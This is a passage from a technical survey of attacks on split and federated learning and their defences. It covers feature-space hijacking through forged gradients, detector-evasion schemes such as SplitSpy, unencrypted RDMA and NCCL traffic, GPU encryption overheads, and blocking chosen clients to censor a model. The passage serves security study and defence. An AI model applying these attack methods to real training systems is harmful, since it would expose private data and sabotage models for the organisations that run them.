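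NoPeek's results depend on the attack. With α = 0.4 on CIFAR-100, it raised SDAR's error from 0.0220 to 0.0414 and lowered training accuracy from 96.3% to 94.3%. Raising α to 0.8 increased the error only to 0.0433, while training accuracy fell to 74.6%. Zhu, Luo and colleagues conclude that decorrelation is not a viable defence, because some images remained recognisable even then. That is fair for a hospital that must keep every scan secret, but α = 0.4 nearly doubled the error with only a small loss of accuracy. Their attacker also knew about the defence and trained its simulator with the same penalty, so the test was harder than one with an unprepared attacker.

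Erdoğan and colleagues found that NoPeek made the images recovered by UnSplit somewhat worse but did not stop the attacker from copying f. With three client layers on MNIST, a model using the copy was 96.35% accurate, compared with 96.34% for the original.

Several simpler changes did little against SDAR. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised the attack's error only to 0.0250 at a rate of 0.8, while training accuracy fell to 40.2%. Penalties on large weights had no clear effect. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack, but its error was still falling at the end of the test even when the server had only 650 parameters. Narrower networks leaked less because they send fewer numbers for each image.

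ResSFL, a defence from 2022, trains the client's layers against a simulated attacker. Semenov and colleagues describe such defences as effective even against an attacker who knows the client's weights, but cite a 27% increase in computation. That increase may be too much for an organisation that chose split learning because its devices are slow.

#### Computing on encrypted activations

With homomorphic encryption, the server could run its layers on encrypted activations, calculate the loss and return an encrypted gradient. Erdoğan and colleagues recommend this kind of protection because adding client layers makes their attack harder but does not guarantee that it will fail.

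The main obstacle to cryptographic defences is their overhead. Basic homomorphic schemes support only addition and multiplication, so the server has to approximate functions such as ReLU in both the forward and backward passes. Zhu, Luo and colleagues consider this to require too much computation for deep networks. Secure multi-party computation lets the client and server compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other, but they expect it to need so much computation and communication that it would cancel out the benefits of split learning.

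A client that trusts its server doesn't need either method, because TLS already hides the activations and returned gradients from an eavesdropper.

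## From 2020: forged gradients that take over a split-learning client

An attacker who can forge the returned gradients as well as eavesdrop can train the client to send activations that are easy to decode, instead of having to decode whatever the client sends.

Suppose the client's part of the model has one weight, w = 1, and its input is x = 2, so it sends the activation z = wx = 2. The attacker wants the client to send 3, so it replies with the gradient of ½(z − 3)² with respect to z, which is z − 3 = −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the client changes w to 1 − 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = 1.2, and next time it sends 2.4. The attacker replies with −0.6, and the client then sends 2.64. The activation keeps moving towards 3, although the attacker knows neither w nor x.

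The client cannot check these gradients because it doesn't have the server's layers. Asking the server for the model's accuracy doesn't help, because a dishonest server could train a second, legitimate model on the same activations and report that model's results. In U-shaped split learning the client calculates the loss itself, but the server can still use the second model to supply outputs that make the loss fall, while taking the gradients for f from elsewhere.

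### Feature-space hijacking

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, built an attack on this weakness, which they named feature-space hijacking. Their attacker is a malicious server that doesn't know the client's architecture, its weights or even the task. It does have unlabelled data of the same kind as the client's, X_pub. If the client trains on faces, for example, X_pub contains other faces. The server trains three networks:

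- The pilot network, f̃, turns images into activations of the same size as the client's.
- The inverse network, f̃⁻¹, turns those activations back into images.
- The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a set of activations came from f̃ and not from the client's network, f.

If f produced the same activations as f̃, the attacker could decode them with f̃⁻¹. The direct way to achieve this would be to minimise the distance between f(x) and f̃(x), but the attacker doesn't have the client's x. It uses D instead, to make the client's activations look as though f̃ had produced them. Each step of the setup phase runs as follows:

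1. The client sends f(X_priv), the activations for a batch of its private images.
2. The attacker runs a batch of its own images through f̃ and f̃⁻¹, and adjusts both networks to reduce the mean squared error between f̃⁻¹(f̃(X_pub)) and X_pub.
3. It adjusts D to minimise log(1 − D(f̃(X_pub))) + log D(f(X_priv)). This falls as D gives higher probabilities to the pilot's activations and lower ones to the client's.
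4. It computes log(1 − D(f(X_priv))), which falls as the client's activations get better at fooling D. It sends the client the gradient of this loss in place of the real one.
5. The client updates f as usual.

In the inference phase, the attacker applies f̃⁻¹ to the activations the client sends. The experiments used the Wasserstein loss, a variant of the losses in steps 3 and 4 that makes this kind of training more stable.

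The attack recovered accurate images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST within 1,000 steps, roughly one pass through MNIST at 64 images per batch. It needed about 2,000 steps for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters in 1,623 classes, and 3,000 for CelebA. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error, whereas giving it many layers largely defeated passive attacks such as FORA. FORA has to imitate whatever network the client has trained, while hijacking makes the client imitate a simple network that the attacker chose.

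The attacker's images don't have to match the client's closely. An attacker with UTKFace, a more varied collection of faces, reconstructed a client's CelebA portraits almost as well as an attacker with other CelebA images. An attacker with only CelebA also recovered pictures of infants from a client using UTKFace, although CelebA has none. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit from the attacker's copy of MNIST, the reconstruction error for that digit was only slightly higher than for the others, except when the digit was 0.

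The discriminator only makes the two sets of activations look alike overall, so an individual image can still end up with the wrong code. When Gawron and Stubbings (2022) removed bags from the attacker's Fashion-MNIST images in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, the attack reconstructed some of the client's bags as shoes.

An attacker who wants only one attribute can replace f̃⁻¹ with a classifier trained on labelled public images. On faces, this version inferred gender with over 90% accuracy and took fewer steps than full reconstruction. But hijacking failed in the tests on fully connected client networks described in the previous section.

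### What an attacker on the network would need

In these experiments the server was the attacker, and nobody attacked the link. The claim that a channel attacker could do the same is therefore an inference. Such an attacker would have to read the activations, replace each returned gradient before it reaches the client, and hold similar public data. Steps 2 to 4 require nothing else, so the attacker would not need the labels or the server's layers. The closest support is a remark by Pasquini and colleagues that, when a network is split among several parties, any party in the chain can discard the gradient it receives and pass on a forged one.

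A channel attacker would still have a harder job than a malicious server, for three reasons. It has to train its networks while the client waits for a reply, so it might cause a timeout if it is slow. It cannot prolong training, whereas a server can report poor results until the client has run enough steps. And an attacker on one client's link loses control when that client's turn ends, because the next client receives f and trains it with real gradients. In SplitFed, averaging would dilute the hijacked copy. Pasquini and colleagues found that the number of clients doesn't matter, but they studied an attacker that answers all of them.

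### SplitGuard: testing the server with wrong labels

The hijacker's loss doesn't contain the labels, so changing them makes no difference to its gradients. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) tests for this by having the client occasionally send a batch with random labels. An honest server's gradients then push f away from what it has learned, so they are longer than usual and point in a different direction.

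The client doesn't update f with the gradients from these fake batches. It stores them in a set F and divides the regular gradients at random into R₁ and R₂, which together form R. For two sets A and B, let θ(A, B) be the angle between their sums and d(A, B) the difference between their average lengths. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the client computes

S = [θ(F, R)·d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂)·d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)].

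The SplitGuard score is σ(αS)^β, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The tests used α = 7 and β = 1. Suppose the angle between the fake and regular gradients is 1.5 radians and their lengths differ by 4, while the two regular sets are 0.5 radians apart and their lengths differ by 0.5. Then S = (1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.5)/(4 + 0.5) = 1.28, and the score is 0.9999. If the fake gradients look like regular ones, S is 0 and the score is 0.5. The client treats a score below 0.9 as a sign of hijacking.

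Erdoğan and colleagues ran 100 honest and 100 hijacked training runs on each dataset, with fake batches making up a tenth of the total. They tried several ways of reaching a decision. The fast rule raises the alarm at a single low score, while the voting rule averages the scores in groups of five and follows the majority. Both caught every attack. The table shows how often they accused an honest server, and what share of the first pass through the data had gone by when they detected a dishonest one:

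| Data | Fast: false alarms | Fast: time to detection | Voting: false alarms | Voting: time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

The fast rule would stop nine out of ten honest runs on CIFAR-100. The voting rule is much more reliable, but on MNIST it takes about 515 steps to detect the attack, roughly half the number the attack needs to produce accurate images, so an attacker could learn something before the client stops. A server that averaged the hijacking loss with the honest one raised its scores, but both rules still caught it every time. The fake batches had no consistent effect on the model's accuracy and made training about 22% slower.

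Erdoğan and colleagues also tried a simpler check, in which the client trains a small linear classifier on its own activations and treats poor accuracy as a sign of attack. They compared honest training with a server that trained on random labels. On MNIST, the classifier was 92.1% accurate after honest training and 91.5% after training on random labels. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 28.3% and 28.9%. Activations can evidently stay informative when f has been trained for a different objective, and a hijacker needs them to be informative. An honest server might also fail to detect someone on the link hijacking its client, because its own layers could still learn to classify the activations.

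### SplitSpy: an honest model as cover

In 2023, Fu, Ma and colleagues, in *Focusing on Pinocchio’s Nose*, showed that a malicious server can use SplitGuard's own test against it. A record with a wrong label confuses an honest model, so a server that keeps such a model can work out which records are fake. Their attack, SplitSpy, handles each batch as follows:

1. The server runs the activations through its honest model and finds the probability that the model gives to each label the client sent.
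2. It marks the records with the lowest probabilities as suspicious. It marks 40% of them while the honest model is still poor, and 10% once its accuracy passes 30%.
3. For the suspicious records, it returns gradients from the honest model.
4. For the rest, it returns hijacking gradients, and it uses these records to train the honest model further.

The fake batches then produce unusual gradients, as they would with an honest server. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, SplitSpy's scores fell within the range of honest training, and after 150 steps they were generally close to 1. Fu and colleagues show this in plots but don't give an evasion rate. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images had a structural similarity of about 0.66 to the originals, much the same as with undetected hijacking. When SplitGuard stopped ordinary hijacking, the similarity was 0.086.

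If the client keeps its labels, the server has to infer them first. Fu and colleagues propose using ExPLoit for this and cite an accuracy of 97.5% after one pass through the data. But SplitGuard reached its decisions during the first pass, when ExPLoit is much less accurate. Fu and colleagues report no experiment combining the two attacks.

SplitSpy's method might be easier for a channel attacker than for a malicious server. The channel attacker wouldn't need an honest model, because it already intercepts the real server's gradients, with one row for each record. Wrong labels tend to produce long gradients, so the attacker could pass on the longest rows unchanged and forge the others. None of these studies tested this attack.

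### Gradients Scrutinizer: comparing gradients by class

Fu and colleagues responded to their own attack with a detector that sends no fake data. In ordinary classification, records with the same label produce similar gradients, which is also what allows an eavesdropper to infer labels. Hijacking gradients have no such pattern. The client knows the labels, so it can compare every pair of gradients in a batch by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Their detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, combines three measures:

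- The gap, G, is the average similarity of pairs with the same label minus that of pairs with different labels.
- The fitting error, E, shows how far the two averages stray from a smooth curve as training goes on. Hijacking is less stable than honest training, so its error is larger.
- The overlap, V, is the share of the combined range of similarities that both groups of pairs cover, after the client has removed outliers.

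With Fu and colleagues' settings, the score is σ(6(Ĝ·Ê·V̂ − 0.8)), where Ĝ = G^0.8, Ê = −ln(9E + e⁻³) and V̂ = −ln(0.1V + e⁻¹). The client stops if the score is below 0.49. Even with no fitting error and no overlap, the product of the three terms is 3G^0.8, so an honest server passes only if G is at least 0.19. G might not reach that on a task whose classes are hard to separate early on.

The researchers chose these settings on Fashion-MNIST, then tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. The detector starts at step 50 and considers ten scores at a time, so its first decision comes at step 59. It caught hijacking at that step on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's images then had a similarity of 0.086, compared with 0.701 without a detector. The detector also caught SplitSpy on CIFAR-10. Fu and colleagues again present their evidence as score plots, without detection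 or false-alarm rates, which makes comparison with SplitGuard difficult. The detector performed less well with batches of 16 and with an uneven version of MNIST.

In four further attacks, the server knew about the detector. In one, it sent a mixture of 80% honest and 20% hijacking gradients, and in another it switched between the two every ten steps. In the other two, it built the labels into its own networks. The detector caught all four attacks before they recovered anything recognisable. The first two are the most relevant to a channel attacker, who could mix or alternate forged gradients with the server's real ones.

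Fu and colleagues also present a proof that honest and hijacking gradients must differ in this way, but one step is invalid. Because the hijacking loss contains no labels, they infer that its gradients have the same average in every class. But the gradients depend on the activations, which can differ between classes, as they do for a handwritten 1 and an 8. The detector therefore relies on a difference seen in experiments, which a future attack might be able to hide.

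### SplitOut: comparing gradients with a rehearsal

Both detectors need several hand-picked settings. *SplitOut* (Erdogan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a standard method for finding outliers. Before split learning starts, the client trains the whole network by itself on 1% of its data (nine batches for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10) to collect a small sample of honest gradients.

When real training begins, the client calculates a *local outlier factor* for each gradient it receives. This compares how densely packed the sample is around the gradient's nearest neighbours and around the gradient itself. If a gradient lies 6 units from its neighbours and they lie 2 units from theirs, its factor is roughly (1/2)/(1/6) = 3. A factor near 1 is normal. The client stops training if most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

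In 100 runs on each of SplitGuard's four datasets, SplitOut caught every case of hijacking, SplitSpy and a backdoor attack delivered through gradients. Detection took 10 to 13 batches, close to the minimum of ten gradients that SplitOut needed. It raised no false alarms on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the false alarm rate was 2%, falling to zero when the client rehearsed with 10% of its data. These low rates depended on waiting for ten gradients. When the client judged each gradient alone after rehearsing with 1% of its data, it wrongly flagged 58% of honest servers on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-100. Against a server that averaged the honest and hijacking losses, SplitOut caught between 98% and 100% of attacks.

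Erdogan and colleagues attribute the result to honest gradients lying close together, with malicious ones scattered widely around them.

This detector has the best published rates of the three, but the client must know the architecture of the server's layers and be able to run them, so it may suit a hospital better than a phone. The tests also covered only the first pass through the data. An attacker on the link could wait and start forging gradients later, when the few gradients from an early rehearsal might no longer resemble honest ones.

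### Why noise only delays hijacking

A client could also try to make itself harder to steer. Gawron and Stubbings tested differential privacy for this purpose. Their client limits the size of its gradients and adds noise to them before it updates f. They ran the attack on MNIST with batches of 64:

| Privacy setting | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 10,000 | accurate images |
| ε = 100 | 10,000 | fairly accurate images |
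| ε = 10 | 10,000 | poor images, error still falling |
| ε = 10 | 100,000 | accurate images |
| ε = 0.5 | 100,000 | much larger error, still falling |

Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy "can at most delay" the attack. The noise has to be weak enough for f to learn the intended task, so f can also learn the attacker's task. As with gradient noise against FORA, the formal guarantee doesn't cover the activations the attacker reads.

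A delay may still be useful, since many training runs are shorter than 100,000 steps, which is more than 100 passes through MNIST. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest combining noise with SplitGuard to give the client more time to detect an attack. However, when Fu and colleagues repeated the test, noise at ε = 0.5 reduced an honest CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 83.4% to 66.0%.

NoPeek, which penalises activations that depend strongly on the input, didn't stop hijacking either. On MNIST, NoPeek worked only when the penalty was so large that f could hardly learn any task, and the server overcame even that by multiplying its own loss by 25. A channel attacker could multiply the forged gradients the same way.

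Reducing the detail in the data before training was more promising. Gawron and Stubbings compressed CelebA portraits to a few principal components, the main ways the pictures differ, and the hijacker could no longer recover identifiable faces. But the model's task was only to tell men from women, and many tasks need finer detail.

In *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*, Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023) add noise to the activations themselves and randomly switch some of them off. This at least protects the values the attacker reads. On CIFAR-100, the defence reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 74.4% at ε = 4, and to 65.3% at ε = 1. Khan and Michalas report that function secret sharing, a form of secure multi-party computation, protects against hijacking, but consider it far from practical.

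### Authentic gradients and honest servers

A client that receives a gradient needs to know whether the gradient came unaltered from the server and whether the server is honest. Message authentication checks only the first, which is enough to stop an attacker on the channel from hijacking the client.

Authentication does not stop a malicious server, which, like a dishonest worker, holds a valid key. SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut try to detect such a server by examining what the gradients are training the client to do. They should also detect gradients forged on an unprotected link, since the client receives the same kind of gradients in either case. But the client could not tell from an alarm whether the server or the network was responsible, and the attacker would have had at least ten training steps before the alarm, or several hundred with SplitGuard's voting rule.

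A server can also pass all three tests and still spy on its client. Khan and Michalas point out that PCAT, FORA and similar attacks cause little disruption to training. A server that uses FORA returns honest gradients, so these detectors have nothing to find.

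## From 2020: encrypting and authenticating the training network

An attacker on the channel can read or forge training traffic only if it is unprotected, and common tools often leave it unprotected by default. NCCL, the NVIDIA library that moves gradients between graphics processors (GPUs), does not encrypt network traffic by default. According to *Setup*, a page of NVIDIA's manual for the library, users are responsible for running it on a secure network. PyTorch, a popular training framework, can use NCCL for distributed training, so a team may be sending its gradients unencrypted without having chosen to.

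### What the channel must guarantee

| Guarantee | Meaning | Attacks it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Only the intended receiver can read a message | reconstructing records from gradients or activations, inferring labels, copying the model |
| Integrity | The receiver detects any change | harmful changes to updates, altered global models, forged returned gradients |
| Origin | The receiver knows who sent the message | posing as the server or as another worker |
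| Freshness | The receiver recognises an old message | replaying an update or a model from an earlier round |

Encryption alone provides only secrecy. In AES counter mode, a common encryption method, the sender combines each bit of the message with one bit of a secret stream. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted message, the same bit flips in the decrypted one. Computers store the sign of a number in a single bit at a fixed position, so an attacker could reverse every gradient in a message without being able to read any of them.

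AES-GCM, which NVIDIA uses for links between protected chips, prevents this. It combines counter mode with a tag that the sender computes from the encrypted message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if it doesn't match the one sent. To stop replays, the tag must also cover a counter or round number.

No combination of these guarantees prevents an attacker from dropping or delaying messages, or from learning something from their sizes and timing.

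### Why TLS does not cover RDMA

TLS normally encrypts data before a program hands them to the operating system, which sends them over a TCP connection. This works for a hospital that joins federated training over the internet. Large clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead, either on InfiniBand, a type of network designed for it, or on Ethernet, where it is called RoCE. Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, describe how a transfer works:

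1. Each program registers a block of memory with its network card.
2. The programs exchange the addresses of these blocks, and the tokens that permit access to them, over an ordinary TCP connection.
3. The sending program tells its card which data to send.
4. The card reads the data directly from memory and puts them on the network.
5. The receiving card writes them into the other machine's memory, without involving that machine's processor.

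TLS can protect the exchange in step 2, but the operating system never handles the data in steps 4 and 5. Inavolu and Hasan point out that TLS and any IPsec software in the operating system therefore don't protect that data, and that anyone who taps the cable or controls a switch can read everything. Protecting step 2 doesn't keep the tokens secret either, because the cards send them again, unencrypted, with the data.

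In *sRDMA*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020) call these tokens weak protection. An eavesdropper can read the messages, and an active attacker can change them in transit. RDMA packets have a checksum that catches accidental errors, but it uses no secret key, so an attacker who changes a packet can recalculate the checksum.

In 2005, an internet standards document required RDMA protocols to allow for integration with IPsec and TLS, but in 2020 Taranov and colleagues reported that IPsec still did not support RDMA.

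A program could encrypt its data before the network card reads them, but this would add work to the processors that RDMA is meant to relieve. In all-reduce, each worker must add its own gradient to the partial sum it receives, so it would have to decrypt every incoming message and encrypt every outgoing one.

### Attacks on InfiniBand and RoCE

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) identified ten vulnerabilities in the design of InfiniBand-based networks and in the network cards, and used them in six attacks. The attacks included injecting packets in someone else's name, accessing memory without authorisation, and breaking or slowing connections. The paper concluded that existing protections were insufficient against attackers inside the network and attackers on the connected machines. It found that secrecy and integrity both fail against an attacker inside the network, which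 is the channel attacker's position.

*NeVerMore* (2022) considers an endpoint attacker, a user without administrator rights on a machine that uses RDMA. This user can inject packets into any RDMA connection that the machine's network card has set up, even another user's. The operating system cannot prevent this because it does not handle the packets. The researchers used this weakness to gain unauthorised access to remote solid-state drives through NVMe-over-Fabrics, a widely used storage protocol. They carried out four attacks on RDMA and seven on the storage protocol, and confirmed them on its two most popular implementations.

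Neither study attacked a training job, but both are relevant to training. Someone who can change RDMA packets can change gradients, or the partial sums in ring all-reduce. Clusters also use RDMA to load training data from storage and to save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model. An attacker who can write to those drives could poison the data or the model even if the gradient traffic were protected. Encrypting the link might not stop the *NeVerMore* attacker, because that attacker sends packets from the machine itself, and the machine's network card might encrypt them along with the genuine ones.

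### Moving the cryptography into the network card

A network card that handles the data can also encrypt them. Taranov and colleagues designed sRDMA on this principle and built it with programmable network cards. The cards at both ends share secret keys and can authenticate packet headers or whole packets, encrypt the contents, and protect access to memory. A training job needs authentication of whole packets, because authenticating only the headers, though it should take less work, would leave the gradients open to alteration.

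In a talk on the design, Taranov said sRDMA prevents eavesdropping, spoofing, replay and man-in-the-middle attacks. sRDMA is compatible with InfiniBand and both versions of RoCE.

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* describes a different approach, in which a programmable switch encrypts RDMA traffic with AES-128. Servers would not need new network cards, but data would still travel unencrypted between each server and its switch. An attacker who tapped that cable could read it.

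### What NCCL can encrypt now

NCCL now has optional encryption. It seems to have arrived with version 2.32, since the NVIDIA manual for that version has a section on it and NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* doesn't list it as a new feature. Users must build NCCL with the OpenSSL 3 cryptographic library and give every process in the job the same secret key of at least 32 bytes. NCCL then sets up a TLS 1.3 connection between each pair of processes that communicate over TCP, with new encryption keys for every connection. If the key is invalid or the TLS software is missing, NCCL reports an error instead of continuing without encryption.

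The protection covers only TCP connections that NCCL manages itself. According to NVIDIA, it does not cover InfiniBand or other RDMA traffic, NVLink (NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs), shared memory, or plugins that send data their own way. On a cluster with InfiniBand, NCCL could therefore encrypt the messages that set up and coordinate a job while the gradients still cross the network in clear text. Users could turn InfiniBand off to make NCCL send the gradients over TCP as well, but they would lose InfiniBand's speed.

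Because all the processes share one key, it also proves only that a message comes from someone in the job, not from which worker. An outsider without the key cannot join in, but a dishonest worker who also controls part of the network could pose as any other worker. This matters little when one company owns all the machines, but participants who don't trust each other would need a separate key or certificate for each worker. The manual also leaves key distribution to users, who must do it safely because anyone who intercepts the key can join the job.

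### Encryption as a cloud setting

Some cloud services can encrypt traffic outside the training software. Amazon SageMaker, a service for training models, lets customers turn on encryption between the machines in a job. In *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*, AWS tells customers with a private network to first allow two kinds of traffic, which IPsec uses to agree on keys and carry encrypted packets.

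The setting is off by default, although SageMaker runs jobs inside a virtual private cloud, a section of Amazon's network isolated from other customers. AWS explains that distributed training usually transmits information about the model, such as its weights, and not the training dataset. However, gradient matching and attribute inference can still recover personal data from this traffic. AWS recommends encryption for healthcare, where such leaks would be especially harmful.

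Encryption slows training more when the machines communicate more. AWS warns that it can make training slower and more expensive, particularly with distributed deep learning. It usually doesn't affect simpler built-in methods such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and it doesn't affect jobs on a single machine.

### Links, hosts or jobs

Data centres can also encrypt traffic in their network hardware. MACsec protects each Ethernet link, IPsec protects traffic between two hosts or networks, and the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) of Ultra Ethernet protects each job's traffic. Ultra Ethernet is a version of Ethernet for artificial intelligence and scientific computing, with its own form of RDMA. An industry consortium released its first full specification in June 2025, as Meanor (2025) reported in *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale*.

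| Protection | What it secures | Where the data are in clear text | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | one link | in both machines and every switch between them | operators of the cards and switches |
| IPsec | the path between two hosts or gateways | in those hosts or gateways | whoever runs them, such as the cloud provider |
| Ultra Ethernet TSS | one job's or tenant's traffic | in the machines that run the job | the machines in that security domain |
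| TLS in NCCL | one TCP connection | in the two processes | every process in the job |

Suppose a gradient passes through two switches on its way from one worker to another. With MACsec, the first worker's network card encrypts the gradient, each switch decrypts it and encrypts it again with another key, and the second worker's network card decrypts it. Someone who taps any of the three cables cannot read the gradient, but an attacker who controls either switch can read and change it. The next device will accept the altered version because it carries a valid tag.

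Switch operators also control the keys. Nokia's *What encryption options do I have in NFM-P?*, for example, describes how administrators use a network management system to configure the keys for links between switches. MACsec therefore protects a cloud provider from wiretaps, but does not protect its customers from the provider or from someone who breaks into the management system.

Inavolu and Hasan use MACsec to protect RDMA. They move the RDMA software to a data processing unit, a network card with its own processors, where a dedicated circuit encrypts packets with AES-GCM before they leave. Programs can request a machine with both RDMA and MACsec, so the scheduler does not place a sensitive job on an unprotected machine. This would stop a passive tap, but they also name a rogue switch as a threat, and ordinary link-by-link MACsec would let that switch decrypt all the traffic it forwards.

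IPsec closes this gap because the switches along the path never have the keys. If it runs in the network card instead of the operating system, it can also protect RoCE. However, it distinguishes between hosts but not between jobs, so two customers' jobs on the same pair of hosts might share one protected connection. It can also require many keys, since 1,000 hosts form 499,500 possible pairs, although a ring uses only 1,000 of them. Google's PSP, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, uses some of IPsec's mechanisms but was designed for network hardware. The card derives the keys for incoming connections from a single device key, so it doesn't have to store a long list of them.

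Ultra Ethernet's TSS gives each job or customer its own security domain. Neither the switches nor tenants on the same network but outside the domain can read the job's traffic. This is the hardest of the three for a channel attacker to bypass.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that data centres need all three protocols. The article promotes Rambus, which sells hardware for all of them, so its conclusion deserves some caution. If TSS already protects a job's gradients, MACsec adds little to their secrecy, but it hides the network addresses from anyone who taps a cable. It also covers traffic that TSS does not, such as network management messages.

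### The cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs

All these protocols leave the data in clear text inside the machines. A company that rents GPUs may not want to trust their owner either. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that even the operating system and the machine's owner cannot inspect.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead of this protection. The paper assumes an attacker who controls all the software on the host and can tap the wires between chips, but cannot look inside the processors or the GPUs. The host can therefore act as a man in the middle between the GPUs, so they must encrypt and authenticate everything they send to each other.

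The slowdown on four GPUs ranged from 3.29 times for ResNet-50, an image classifier, to about 42 times for two large versions of the language model GPT-2. Lee and colleagues give an average slowdown of 8.68 times across six models. This is probably a geometric mean, since the ordinary mean of their figures would be at least 16. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times, and the largest model, GPT-2 XL, took 81.8 times as long as it did without protection.

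#### Where the slowdown comes from

In a ring all-reduce across n GPUs, each GPU sends n − 1 partial sums and then n − 1 totals, and receives the same number of each. It has to encrypt and tag each message it sends, and check and decrypt each one it receives. Each GPU therefore performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce, or 12 with four GPUs.

A training step involves many all-reduces. PyTorch collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket is full, while the GPU is still computing the remaining gradients. With k buckets, each GPU performs 4k(n − 1) operations per step. On four GPUs, ResNet-50 has 5 buckets and needs 60 operations, while GPT-2 XL has 142 buckets and needs 1,704.

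Without encryption, small buckets save time because sending and computing overlap. For GPT-2 XL, communication that did not overlap with computation took up at most 2.6% of a step. Encryption adds cryptographic work for every bucket, and there is not enough computation to overlap with all of it. The authentication tag is harder to speed up on a GPU than the encryption, because AES can encrypt many blocks at once but each stage of the tag calculation needs the result of the previous one. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each message into chunks and calculating their tags in parallel.

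They then made the buckets larger. The table shows the effect on GPT-2 XL with two GPUs, where the cost of one transfer at the default size is 1 and the last column multiplies the two before it:

| Bucket setting | Transfers per step | Cost per transfer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
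| 800 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

At 400 MB, each transfer carried about ten times as much data as at the default setting but took only 60% longer. At 800 MB, the GPU could no longer do all the tag calculations in parallel, and the total time rose again.

With 400 MB buckets, training GPT-2 XL took 1.62 times as long as unprotected training on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. The four-GPU figure is inconsistent with the speedup that Lee and colleagues report. They say the larger buckets made protected training on four GPUs 7.31 times as fast, which would reduce the slowdown from 41.6 times to 5.7, not 3.03. The count of nine transfers also looks too low, since at about 430 MB each they total 3.9 GB, while the model's gradients take up about 6 GB. Larger buckets clearly help a great deal, but the remaining slowdown on four GPUs may be closer to six times than three.

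The slowdown from encryption depends on how the GPUs divide the work and exchange data. When each GPU stored only part of GPT-2 XL and fetched the rest as needed, a step required five group operations instead of 142 all-reduces, and encryption made training on two GPUs only 21% slower. Replacing the ring with a tree made protected training take 1.81 times as long on average, because the GPUs in the middle of the tree had to decrypt messages from two others while the rest waited.

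#### How far the figures apply

The largest slowdowns came from training GPT-2, which left so little memory free that each GPU processed only one example per step. The GPUs therefore did very little computation between exchanges of the full gradient. A job that processes more examples before each exchange would lose proportionally less time.

Lee and colleagues also emulated the encryption between GPUs, because NVIDIA had not released drivers that supported protected training on several GPUs in one virtual machine. They wrote their own encryption software and checked it against NVIDIA's real protection on a single H100. The run times differed by 13–16% for the image classifiers and by about 1.3% for the language models. But a single GPU doesn't exchange gradients with other GPUs, so this comparison provides little evidence about the part of the system that caused the slowdown.

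Newer hardware should reduce that part considerably. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the mode for protecting several GPUs of the H100's generation does not encrypt at all. The next generation, Blackwell, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed. One user later reported that full NVLink encryption was working on machines with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. The slowdowns of 42 and 82 times therefore apply to encryption in software and should not be taken as a forecast for current machines.

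Fast encryption on NVLink does not solve the problem for jobs that run on several servers. In the design that Lee and colleagues studied, gradients that leave a server pass through its main processor, which has to encrypt them. NVIDIA puts the speed of this encryption at about 4 GB per second, but Lee and colleagues reached only 1.82 GB per second with their own software. At 4 GB per second, encrypting GPT-2 XL's 6 GB of gradients once would take 1.5 seconds. In the unencrypted tests on two GPUs, a complete training step took at most about 0.8 seconds for any model.

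## From 2022: attacks that work on encrypted traffic

An attacker can still drop or delay encrypted and authenticated messages and record their sizes and timing. That is enough to make a model fail on one kind of data, slow down a training cluster, or reveal what type of neural network a client is training.

### Choosing which clients to silence

In federated learning, the server averages whatever updates arrive, so an attacker who blocks some clients changes what the model learns. Blocking clients at random does little harm if others hold similar data. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can do much more damage by blocking the few clients that hold examples of one class. They suggest that an attacker could use this to censor a word-prediction model in a minority language, whose speakers may mostly connect through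 the same networks.

When clients encrypt their updates, the attacker cannot see who holds which class. It can work this out from the global model, which it gets by joining the training as a client. It also needs its own examples of the target class:

1. In each round, the attacker notes which clients take part.
2. It measures the loss of the old and the new global model on its examples.
3. It credits the fall in loss to every client that took part in the round.
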